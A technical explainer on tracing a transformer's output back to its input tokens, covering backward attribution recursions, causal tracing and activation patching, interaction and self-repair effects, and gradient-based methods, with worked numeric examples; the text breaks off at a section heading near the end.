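# Tracing a transformer's output back to its input tokens through the indirect effects of hidden states

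## How an input token influences an output through hidden states

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of text fragments, or tokens, and computes a prediction from them. Nearly all current language models are transformers that predict the next token. Input attribution assigns each input token a number, its influence score, for its part in producing a particular output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists auditing and debugging among the uses of these scores.

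Assigning the scores is difficult because most tokens affect the output indirectly, through several steps. A token changes the hidden states at its own position, these change hidden states at later positions and in higher layers, and the final hidden state determines the prediction. Backward attribution methods trace this chain from the prediction back to the tokens, one layer at a time.

### From tokens to logits

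Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) use the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. A competent model continues it with "Seattle". The model first splits the prompt into tokens, each a word or part of one, and looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, in a table of learned values. In a large model, an embedding typically contains a few thousand numbers. Older models add a second vector to mark the token's position in the sequence. Most current models instead encode position in the attention step, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*.

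The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes two updates for every position, the first with attention and the second with a feed-forward block, or MLP (multi-layer perceptron), and adds them to the vector already there. A hidden state is the vector that the model holds for one token position after one layer. For layer l and position i,

h(l, i) = h(l − 1, i) + attention update + MLP update.

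Each layer only adds to the hidden state it receives, so each position carries a running sum of its embedding and every layer's contribution so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. Barez and colleagues write a hidden state at any depth as the embedding plus all the updates from the layers below it, which lets an analyst separate the hidden state into those terms.

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel. From the hidden state at every position, a head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, each with its own learned matrix. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each position j, divides by the square root of the number of entries in each key, and applies the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares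 that add up to 1. These shares are the attention weights. The head then multiplies each position's value by its attention weight and sums the results, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back to the width of the residual stream. The queries and keys thus determine how much of each position's value the head copies. In a decoder, the kind of transformer that generates text, a mask sets the attention weight on every later position to zero, so the hidden states at "Needle" can depend on those at "Space", but not the other way round.

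The MLP block processes each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix to get a longer vector, passes each entry through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. The entries of the longer vector are the block's neurons. Many recent models use a gated version, which makes two such projections of the hidden state and multiplies them entry by entry. A component is anything that adds its output to the residual stream, whether a head, an MLP block or a single neuron.

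The model predicts the next token from only one vector, the final hidden state at the last position, which in this prompt is "downtown". It rescales this vector and takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of every token in the vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the raw score of a candidate next token, and a final softmax converts the logits into probabilities. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes a token's unembedding vector as the direction that increases that token's logit. For the Space Needle prompt, attribution therefore measures how far each input token moved the final hidden state at "downtown" in the "Seattle" direction.

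### Total, direct and indirect effects

Meng and colleagues treat the grid of hidden states as a causal graph with one node for each pair (layer, position). An arrow runs from (l − 1, j) to (l, i) if the first hidden state is used to compute the second, which in a decoder means j ≤ i. Arrows between positions represent only attention, while arrows within a position represent the residual stream, the MLP's update, and whatever a head copies from the position itself.

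Such a graph is easy to experiment on compared with a patient or an economy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues point out in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) that the experimenter has the complete causal model, down to single parameters, and can read or change any variable in it. An intervention sets a token or hidden state to another value and reruns the rest of the model.

The total effect of an intervention is the whole change it causes in the output once everything downstream has recomputed. To isolate the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same change but holds all later components at the values they had in the original run. For the indirect effect, the node itself stays at its original value while the later components take the values they would have had after the change. Write Y(z, m) for the output when the node has value z and the later components have values m, and let m′ be the values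 these components take when z changes to z′. Then

- total effect = Y(z′, m′) − Y(z, m)
- direct effect = Y(z′, m) − Y(z, m)
- indirect effect = Y(z, m′) − Y(z, m)

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, a 2001 conference paper posted online in 2013, Pearl (2013) introduced this way of separating direct and indirect effects and showed that they add up to the total effect in a linear system, but not necessarily in a nonlinear one. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin if and only if treated with a certain drug, which works only alongside aspirin. The drug's direct effect is zero, because it is measured with the patient still taking no aspirin, as before treatment. If aspirin alone does nothing for the illness, the indirect effect is also zero, yet the total effect is a recovery. Such interactions are common in transformers, because an attention head multiplies attention weights by values and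 one token can change both.

The embedding of the token "Needle" enters the residual stream at its own position, and that stream produces the logits for the token after "Needle". It can influence the prediction after "downtown" only if an attention head moves its information to another position. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a node has a direct effect on an output only if it is at the same position, and that at least one head mediates the effect of every other node. In a prompt of a thousand tokens, the first 999 therefore influence the answer only indirectly. The last token also has a direct effect, which, ignoring normalisation, equals the dot product of its embedding with the answer's unembedding vector. Its indirect effects include shaping the queries that the heads use to select from the earlier text.

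Even at the last position, a layer's direct effect on the output can be tiny. McGrath and colleagues ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 factual prompts and, one layer at a time, replaced the layer's output at the final position with its output on other prompts. Changes to early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The direct effect accounted for nearly all of the total effect only in the very last layers.

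### The backward recursion

The simplest way to score a token is to remove it, rerun the model and record the change in the output, which is called the token's leave-one-out effect. This takes one run per token and doesn't show which hidden states carried the influence. Patching experiments can identify those states by replacing one hidden state at a time with one from a run on another prompt, but they need another run for every state tested.

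A backward recursion gets all the scores in one sweep. It needs a number for every arrow in the graph, the link weight, which expresses how strongly the lower node acts on the upper one. The output starts with a score of 1. Every other node u then gets the score

s(u) = Σ w(u → v) · s(v),

where the sum runs over all the nodes v that u feeds. The recursion handles the top layer first, since a node's score depends only on scores above it, and finishes at the embeddings.

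Substituting the formula into itself shows what these scores contain. Replace each s(v) with its own sum over the nodes that v feeds, and multiply out the brackets. Every term is now a product of two link weights along a two-step route from u. Repeat this until every route has arrived at the output, whose score is 1, and what remains is

s(u) = Σ (product of the link weights along p), summed over all paths p from u to the output.

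Each path occurs exactly once, because the sum at any node branches once for each outgoing arrow. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2023) credits the derivative version of this identity to a 1974 result by Bauer. The paper also explains that nobody computes the sum path by path because the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph, while the work of the recursion grows only in proportion to the number of arrows. In a 32-layer model with a 100-token prompt, the first token has nearly 10³⁰ paths to the final hidden state, even with a single arrow for each pair of positions in a layer, but the graph has only about 160,000 arrows.

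### A worked example with three tokens

A model with three tokens, one hidden layer and plain numbers in place of vectors is small enough to work by hand. Let the hidden states be

- h₁ = x₁
- h₂ = x₂ + 0.5 x₁
- h₃ = x₃ + 0.2 x₁ + 0.3 x₂

and let the output, computed at the third position, be

y = h₃ + 0.4 h₁ + 0.6 h₂.

The terms with a weight of 1 represent the residual stream, and those with decimal weights represent attention. With inputs (1, 2, 1), the hidden states are 1, 2.5 and 1.8, and y = 1.8 + 0.4 + 1.5 = 3.7.

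Going backward, the scores of h₁, h₂ and h₃ are simply their weights in y, namely 0.4, 0.6 and 1. One more step down gives the tokens:

- x₁: 1 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.9
- x₂: 1 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.9
- x₃: 1 × 1 = 1

These are backward weights, the change in y per unit of each input. Multiplying each by the token's value gives influence scores of 0.9, 1.8 and 1.0, which add up to 3.7, the whole of y. The path sum gives the same result:

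| Path | Product of link weights | Multiplied by the input |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ → h₁ → y | 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| x₁ → h₂ → y | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.3 |
| x₁ → h₃ → y | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₂ → h₂ → y | 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 | 1.2 |
| x₂ → h₃ → y | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.6 |
| x₃ → h₃ → y | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1.0 |

The first token influences the output through three paths, which contribute 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, for a total of 0.9. An analysis of only the top layer would attribute 0.4 to position 1 and miss more than half of the token's influence, which passes through the hidden states at positions 2 and 3. Setting x₁ to 0 confirms the total, since the hidden states become 0, 2 and 1.6 and the output falls by 0.9 to 2.8.

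The same calculation also works with shares. Of the 2.5 in h₂, 2 comes from x₂ and 0.5 from x₁, or 80% and 20%. The 1.5 that h₂ adds to y therefore splits into 1.2 from x₂ and 0.3 from x₁, as in the table. Some backward methods propagate shares and others propagate slopes, but in a linear model both give the same result.

Either way, the final score is a total over all paths. Du and colleagues observe that a gradient, which is also such a total, doesn't show whether a few paths dominate. Paths with opposite signs can also cancel, so a token with a score near zero may still have changed many hidden states.

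### What the linear example leaves out

Hidden states in a real transformer are vectors, so the link weights are matrices. The recursion still works, but it multiplies matrices instead of numbers. Content-dependent attention weights, nonlinear MLPs and normalisation are harder to handle.

In the example, the output uses h₂ with a constant weight of 0.6. In a transformer, this would be an attention weight, which the model computes from queries and keys that depend on the tokens. Suppose the weight is 0.6 when x₁ = 1 and 0.1 when x₁ = 0. Removing x₁ now lowers y from 3.7 to 1.8, a leave-one-out effect of 1.9, although x₁ supplied only 0.9 of the original 3.7. The 0.9 is a contribution, the share of an output that a method assigns to a part of the computation as it ran, whereas the 1.9 is the effect of changing that part.

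Many backward methods freeze attention, treating attention weights as constants and letting influence flow only through the values that heads copy. Each head then splits into independent linear channels, one from each position it draws on. Ferrando and Voita (2024) use this approach in *Information Flow Routes* to trace a prediction down from the top node. Whether freezing is a flaw depends on the question being asked. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) propose evaluating scores both with attention recomputed after each change to the input and with attention held at its original values. They propose both because the first includes the effect of changes in where the model attends, while the second mostly isolates the content that the tokens carry.

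MLPs make it hard to divide credit for an output among its inputs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a head that has brought features for "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" into one residual stream, where an MLP has to combine them into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. If a neuron does this by computing max(0, a + b − 1), with a and b both equal to 1, its output is 1. Removing either input reduces the output to 0, so each input has an effect of 1 and the two effects add up to 2. A method whose scores must sum to the output needs a rule for splitting the 1 between the inputs, and no rule can match both effects.

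Normalisation rescales a hidden state before a block uses it, and once more before the unembedding. A common form divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries. Since this factor depends on the whole vector, changing one contribution rescales all the others. Researchers usually hold the factor at its value from the original run, which makes the step linear. Most of what remains can then be folded into the neighbouring matrices, as Barez and colleagues note.

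With these features present, the model's equations no longer determine a single set of link weights, so each attribution method has to define its own. Gradient methods use the local slope of every operation. Attention-based methods start from the attention weights, and some correct them for the size of the values that the heads copy. Jantsch and colleagues propagate the unembedding vector backward through a linearised copy of the network. These different choices produce different scores for the same prediction.

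A faithfulness test checks influence scores against the model's behaviour by removing or blanking out tokens according to their scores and measuring how much the output changes. Jantsch and colleagues, for instance, zero the embeddings of the top-scoring tokens, which should make the probability of the correct next token fall sharply. In a second test, they zero the embeddings of all the other tokens instead, which should leave that probability largely intact. Such tests do not always rank scoring methods in the same order.

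## Measuring indirect effects by changing one hidden state at a time

An intervention changes one hidden state and recomputes the rest of the model, which measures that state's effect without any link weights. The result reflects shifts in attention, MLP nonlinearities and normalisation, which backward methods have to simplify. But interventions require many runs, and the effects of different states rarely add up to the output.

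### Networks as causal models

*Neural Network Attributions* (2019) treats a trained network as a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from the ones before it, and scores an input by its average causal effect on an output. Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, define this effect as the average output with the input fixed at one value, minus the average output with the input fixed at a baseline. Both papers relate inputs directly to outputs, leaving out the hidden layers. Reddy and colleagues study indirect effects in which one input affects the output through another, as when a person's socioeconomic status affects income through education. An ordinary network has no connections between its inputs, so they add some before training.

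In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues treated a transformer's attention heads and neurons as mediators, the variables through which a change in the prompt reaches the output. Their test case was gender bias. After "The nurse said that", a GPT-2 model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. To measure how much of this rise passes through one neuron, they kept the original prompt and set only that neuron to its value from the "man" prompt. On one set of test sentences, intervening on only 10 well-chosen attention heads in GPT-2 small changed the bias as much as intervening on all 144.

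### Clean, corrupted and restored runs

Meng and colleagues applied the same idea to whole hidden states and called it causal tracing. It uses three kinds of run:

- In the clean run, the model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown" and the experimenter saves every hidden state.
- In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
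- In the restored run, the subject is still noisy, but the experimenter puts back one saved hidden state, h(l, i). Everything that depends on this state then recomputes.

With P for the probability of the correct answer, the two quantities of interest are

- total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
- indirect effect through h(l, i) = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the share of the lost probability that restoring a single state recovers. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses this measure in its causal tracing.

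Meng and colleagues ran this procedure on 1,000 factual statements in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one hidden state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, about 47% of the loss. This strong effect at the subject, many layers before the output, was the new finding. States at the end of the prompt in the last layers also had strong effects, as one would expect so close to the prediction.

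To find out how that effect reaches the output, Meng and colleagues restored a state at the subject while keeping that position's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. The low-layer states therefore act mainly through MLP blocks in the middle layers. This pattern did not appear when the attention outputs were kept at their corrupted values instead.

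Researchers now often replace the noise with a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend this partly because noise is hard to calibrate. At a level slightly below the one Meng and colleagues used, the model can still produce the right answer. The choice of second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" picks out states that represent the landmark, whereas patching from an Italian version of the sentence picks out states that represent the language. A state that is the same in both runs will show no effect, even if the model depends on it heavily.

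A common test case comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and the usual measure of success is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) patched hidden states on this task across 12 layers and 15 positions. The position of the correct name had a positive effect throughout the network. The position of the other name had a large negative effect in the early layers, which faded by the middle layers. The last position became the active site only in the final two layers, 10 and 11.

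Each of the map's 180 cells needs its own run. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 restored runs, and a thousand such prompts take 480,000. Testing single components takes even more runs. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) count 1,200 attention heads and 76,800 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*. A gradient approximation, which *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses to score layers and heads, needs only two forward passes and one backward pass.

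### From head effects to token scores

Patching produces a number for every layer and position, while input attribution needs one for every token. The bottom row of the map, where the experimenter patches embeddings, does consist of token effects, but it shows nothing about the route. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) instead starts from the effects of attention heads and assigns them to the positions that the heads read. For one head and one position t, its score is

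TI(t) = average over prompts of λ · α(t) · ‖V(t)‖.

Here λ is the change in the probability of the target answer when the experimenter patches the head's output, α(t) is the attention weight on position t, and ‖V(t)‖ is the length of the value vector at t. Each position's total is the sum of its scores from all the heads.

Suppose that two heads matter, with patching effects of 0.30 and 0.10, and that both read positions 1 and 2:

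| Head | Effect λ | Position | Attention weight | Value length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.21 |
| A | 0.30 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.10 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.12 |

Position 1 gets 0.23 and position 2 gets 0.24, although the stronger head places most of its attention on position 1. The total, 0.47, is larger than the combined effect of the heads, 0.40, because value lengths have no fixed scale. Length also doesn't account for direction, so a long value vector raises the score even if the head's output matrix removes most of it or the vector moves the prediction in the wrong direction.

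A more basic problem is that these scores are for positions in the layer where the head reads, and by then a position holds information about more than its own token. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split whole words into two tokens, such as "po" and "or" for "poor", and studied how Llama 2 7B puts them back together. They paired a split that the model reassembled well with one that it reassembled badly, for example "err" and "or" for "error". They then copied the attention output of layer 1 at the second token, "or", from the good run into the bad one. This patch closed 53% of the gap in how closely the state in the final layers matched the state for the unsplit word "poor". Layers are numbered from zero, so the hidden state at "or" carries information about "po" after only two of the model's 32 layers. If a head in layer 20 reads "or", the formula assigns all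 the credit to "or". A full account has to continue backward and divide that credit between the two tokens.

Wang and colleagues continued backward with an experimental method called path patching. It replaces a head's output only along chosen routes, for example straight to the logits, and keeps the other heads at their original values. Starting at the logits, they found three heads at the last position, which they called name movers, that copy the correct name. They then found a group of heads that steers the name movers away from "John" by changing their queries. Repeating the step led to a circuit of 26 heads, the earliest of which detect that a name occurs twice. The second "John" thus influences the answer by changing where later heads attend. Path patching finds this route, which a method that freezes attention would miss. However, each step requires a new sweep over the heads, and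 the result is a diagram of the mechanism without a score for each token.

### Why single effects do not add up

In a linear model, the measured effects add up to the whole output only if every path from the tokens to the output passes through exactly one of the chosen states, as it does when those states are all the positions in one layer. In the earlier three-token example, setting h₁, h₂ and h₃ to zero one at a time lowers the output by 0.4, 1.5 and 1.8, which add up to the full output of 3.7. Including the tokens as well would count the same influence twice, since the hidden states are computed from them.

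Even this rule fails in nonlinear models. Let y = h₁ × h₂, with h₁ = 2 and h₂ = 3. The output is 6, and setting either state to zero removes all of it, so the two effects add up to 12. Now let y = max(h₁, h₂), with both states equal to 1. The output is 1, and setting either state to zero removes nothing, so the effects add up to 0, although setting both to zero would remove the whole output.

Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same two cases as AND and OR gates, and show that the direction of patching matters. Denoising, which includes causal tracing, copies a clean state into a corrupted run and tests whether that state is enough to restore the answer. Noising, which is similar to ablation, copies a corrupted state into a clean run and tests whether the model needs the clean state to keep the answer. With an AND gate, restoring one input achieves nothing because the other is still corrupted,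 but corrupting either input breaks the output. With an OR gate, restoring either input restores the output, but corrupting only one has no effect. Their example of an AND gate is an imagined circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" only if it detects both words. Restoring only one of the words in a corrupted prompt does not restore the answer, so denoising gives a score of zero to each of the two tokens that determine it.

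*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) expresses the difference as a formula. For a chosen hidden state h, let Y(p, q) be the output when the prompt comes from run p and h has its value from run q. Then

- pure indirect effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- pure direct effect = Y(clean, corrupted) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)
- total effect = pure indirect effect + pure direct effect + interaction

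The "direct" effect now covers every route that avoids h, including routes through other hidden states. The interaction is the part of the total effect that appears only when both h and the rest of the model are clean. Denoising measures the pure indirect effect by definition. Noising measures Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted). This difference equals the total effect minus the pure direct effect, which is the pure indirect effect plus the interaction.

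Take h₁ as the chosen state in the two examples, with both states at zero in the corrupted run:

| | y = h₁ × h₂, values 2 and 3 | y = max(h₁, h₂), values 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pure indirect effect (denoising h₁) | 0 | 1 |
| Pure direct effect | 0 | 1 |
| Interaction | 6 | −1 |
| Total effect | 6 | 1 |
| Indirect effect plus interaction (noising h₁) | 6 | 0 |

Both directions of patching are valid, but they measure different effects, and a ranking of components can depend on which one the experimenter picks. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports that the two directions rank GPT-2's attention heads differently on the name task.

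The size of the interactions varies a good deal between experiments. Vig and colleagues found that the summed effects of single heads differed by only 0.7% to 11.3% from the effect of changing all the heads together. Yan and colleagues tested pairs of heads in GPT-2 small on one of the same sets of gender-bias sentences and found clear departures from additivity. The two results are compatible because positive and negative interactions can cancel in a total over all heads. Busigin and Pinter found a strong interaction among three heads in their word-splitting experiment. One head closed 17% of the gap on its own and the other two closed 7% as a pair, but all three together closed 39%.

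Effects measured one at a time can add up to something very different from the total effect. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) patched individual attention heads in models of three sizes and expressed each effect as a fraction of the value in a version trained with reinforcement learning. The fractions add up to 2.5 in the model with 8 billion parameters, 1.7 in the one with 4 billion and −0.4 in the one with 1.7 billion. One head in the smallest model had an effect of −0.35.

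Measuring every interaction is not a realistic way out. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, write the joint effect of ablating a set of components as a sum with one term for every non-empty subset. For two components u and v, the interaction term is

I(u, v) = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating u − effect of ablating v.

Twenty heads have 1,048,575 such terms, counting the 20 single effects.

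### Chaining measured links

Tracing can go wrong if the experimenter measures only how much each state affects the states it feeds, uses these effects as link weights, and combines them by backward recursion. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains why with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the hiker to duck, and ducking caused the hiker to survive, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive.

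In the boulder example, let r be 1 if the boulder rolls and 0 otherwise, and let d be 1 if the hiker ducks and 0 otherwise. The hiker ducks only when the boulder rolls, so d = r, and survival is y = 1 − r(1 − d). In the actual run, all three equal 1. Removing the duck lowers y by 1, and removing the boulder lowers d by 1. With d held at 1, removing the boulder leaves y unchanged, so the direct effect of r on y is 0. The recursion therefore gives the boulder a score of 1 × 1 + 0 = 1, but removing the boulder doesn't change y, because the hiker survives either way.

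Mueller expects failures of this kind to be common among neurons and attention heads, where many paths run in parallel. An exception is a bottleneck through which all the influence must pass, such as the entire residual stream at the end of a layer. But replacing the entire stream at once does not separate the effects of individual positions.

Requiring every state to have a visible effect on the final output can hide how intermediate results arise. Mueller gives an example from Pythia 70M, a small open language model. An earlier analysis of how the model continues numbered lists had found a feature in layer 3 that promotes the next item, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller repeated the analysis with that feature as the target instead of the next token, and found a chain from features for single numbers in layer 0, through features for sequences of numbers, to features for increasing sequences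 in layer 2.

### Self-repair

Trained models also behave somewhat like the maximum example. McGrath and colleagues ablated layers in the 7-billion-parameter model described earlier and found that later layers often compensated for part of the lost contribution. They named this the Hydra effect, and other researchers call it self-repair. It makes a layer's direct and total effects much less correlated than one would expect. Heimersheim and Nanda estimated that self-repair restores about 70% of the lost contribution, so if a component adds 2 to the answer's logit, removing it lowers that logit by only about 0.6. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour for individual heads on ordinary training text, though it was noisy and the amount varied between heads.

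On the name task, the three name movers are the heads that raise the correct answer most directly. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three, the margin between the names, originally 2.57, changed by only 0.28. *MURANO* (2026), which describes a software toolkit for such experiments, reports that replacing the three heads' outputs with averages slightly increased the margin, from 3.484 to 3.520. Wang and colleagues had already identified the reason, which is that GPT-2 small contains backup heads that copy the name to the output once the name movers are gone. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and eight backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. Scores based on single ablations would therefore be far too low for both groups.

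In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute that backups switch on after an ablation. In their account, some later components always oppose an earlier component's signal, so ablating the earlier component also removes that opposition. Suppose a head adds 2 to a logit and a later neuron always subtracts 0.7 times whatever the head writes. Together they add 2 − 1.4 = 0.6 to the logit. Removing the head therefore lowers the logit by 0.6 rather than 2, just as if backups had repaired 70% of the damage.

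Ahmad and colleagues tested this account on four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. They gradually weakened the signal in these neurons until it matched the signal for the opposite verdict, and measured how later neurons and other small components of the network responded. A component that switches on after a failure should respond only past some threshold. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, 52 by opposing the signal and 16 by reinforcing it. On the name task, seven of the ten attention heads that the intervention could reach also responded roughly in proportion, and all seven opposed the signal.

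A backward attribution recursion can include a counterweight like any other path, with a negative weight, but no measurement of the intact model will reveal a truly dormant backup, because it has no effect there. Gong and colleagues prove that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. The straight-line rule covers most of the cases that Ahmad and colleagues examined, but they claim it only for signals between the two natural extremes, and three of the ten heads did not follow it.

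Gong and colleagues find backups by ablating the known components first. Their method, conditional co-ablation, gives a candidate u the score

size of u's effect with the known set removed − size of u's effect with the set intact.

In the maximum example, removing h₂ does nothing while h₁ is present but lowers the output by 1 once h₁ is gone, so h₂ scores 1. On the name task, the method ranked a documented backup head above another head 94.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Starting instead by removing random sets of three heads that did similar damage to the output gave only 40%. The ranking therefore depends on removing the right heads first, and someone has to supply that set.

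*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) also accounts for interactions between components when searching for circuits. The main obstacle to any such search is the number of possible sets of components. GPT-2 XL's 1,200 attention heads form 719,400 pairs, and the count grows steeply for larger groups. Yan and colleagues let each component take a mixture of its original and patched values, and they adjust all the mixtures together by gradient descent instead of trying the sets one by one. A penalty pushes each mixture toward fully patched or untouched. In a test on GPT-2 medium, this was 229 times as fast as a greedy search that adds one component at a time, and the resulting sets had nearly as large an effect.

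## Gradients as a sum over all backward paths

Backpropagation computes derivatives in a neural network. Developers use it in training to find how the error depends on each weight, but it can also find how a logit depends on each hidden state and token embedding. It is a backward recursion whose link weights are local derivatives. One backward pass therefore estimates the effect of every state in the network, whereas patching needs a separate run for each. The estimates are exact only for very small changes, so they can be inaccurate for a change as large as removing a token.

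### The chain rule as a recursion

Let y be the logit of the answer. The link weight from a node u to a node v is the local derivative ∂v/∂u, the change in v per unit of u while v's other inputs stay fixed. Write g(u) for the total derivative of y with respect to u. The chain rule gives

g(u) = Σ (∂v/∂u) · g(v),

with g(y) = 1. This has the same form as the earlier recursion for s(u), so g(u) adds up the products of local derivatives along all paths from u to the output. The gradient at "Needle" thus includes every indirect route, through any number of heads and MLP blocks.

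In a real transformer, g(u) is a vector and the local derivatives are matrices (Jacobians). Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, point out that computing the whole Jacobian from one token to the final hidden state takes thousands of backward passes, one for each entry of that state. A single pass is enough if it starts from one direction, such as the answer's unembedding vector. In one of their examples, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds and the forward pass took 0.069 seconds.

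An attention head passes gradients along two routes. Let its output be o = Σ aⱼvⱼ, with attention weights aⱼ, values vⱼ, and scores sⱼ that go into the softmax. Then

- value route: ∂o/∂vⱼ = aⱼ
- score route: ∂o/∂sⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

The score route leads on to the queries and keys. Frozen attention deletes it, while an ordinary gradient keeps both routes.

### Gradient times input and its relatives

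A derivative is a rate of change, so we estimate an effect by multiplying the derivative by the size of the change. Let x be a token's embedding and x′ a baseline that represents the token's absence, often zero. Let h and h′ be a hidden state's values in a clean run and a corrupted run.

- Gradient times input = (x − x′) · g(x)
- Integrated gradients = (x − x′) · (average of g along the straight line from x′ to x)
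- Attribution patching = (h − h′) · g(h)

Gradient times input is a first-order estimate of the total effect of replacing x with x′. Attribution patching applies the same formula to a hidden state or a component's output, with the corrupted run as the baseline. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a rediscovery of gradient times input. Both also equal integrated gradients with a single step, because integrated gradients in practice averages the gradient over a few points, and a single step uses only the gradient at the actual input.

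The three-token model from earlier shows how the scores differ. Let the attention weight on h₂ be 0.1 + 0.5x₁, which matches the earlier values at x₁ = 1 and x₁ = 0. With inputs (1, 2, 1) and a baseline of zero for every token, the scores are:

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen attention | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Gradient times input | 2.15 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
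| Leave-one-out effect | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 4.7 |

Gradient times input comes much closer than frozen attention to the leave-one-out effect of x₁, because it includes the change in the attention weight. It overshoots by 0.25 because removing x₁ lowers both the weight and h₂, and the gradient estimates each change as if the other had not happened.

Integrated gradients add up to the output, since averaging a derivative along a line and multiplying by the distance gives the total change along that line. They still don't match the leave-one-out effects, because one unit of the output depends on x₁ and x₂ together. Removing either token removes the whole unit, but integrated gradients credit each token with half of it.

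When the inputs move in a straight line, a hidden state may not, which complicates applying integrated gradients to it. A version called conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in the state during that step. The common shortcut multiplies the average gradient by the state's total change. Arora and colleagues found little difference between the two, with average scores of 0.83 and 0.82 on the benchmark described below.

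### A saturated attention head

Suppose a head reads two sources with values 1 and 0 and scores 5 and 0. The softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the output is 0.993. The softmax is saturated, meaning the first weight is so close to 1 that small changes in the score barely move it. The derivative of the output with respect to the first score is therefore only 0.993 × (1 − 0.993), or about 0.007. This derivative understates the first source's importance, because masking that source moves all the attention to the other one and the output falls from 0.993 to 0.

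The value route accounts for the effect that the score route misses. Its derivative is the attention weight, 0.993, and multiplying that by the first source's value of 1 gives 0.993, which is exactly how much the output drops when that source is masked. Backpropagation adds the two routes, so the first source still gets a high attribution score. The two numbers match only because the other source has a value of 0. If both values were 1, masking the first source would change nothing, but the value route would still add 0.993 to its attribution score.

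A token that acts only through the scores has no such protection. Suppose a third token supplies the score of 5 by shaping the head's query. Without that token, both scores are 0, the weights are 0.5 each, and the output falls by 0.493. Gradient times input gives the token 5 × 0.0066 = 0.033, about 7% of its effect. The second "John" in the name task also acts only through the scores. The gradient includes the path through the query but can greatly underweight it.

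Averaging along the line from 0 to 5 solves the problem if there are enough points. The exact average gives 0.493. Five evenly spaced points, ending at the actual input, give 0.37, ten give 0.43 and thirty give 0.47.

### Repairs for attribution patching

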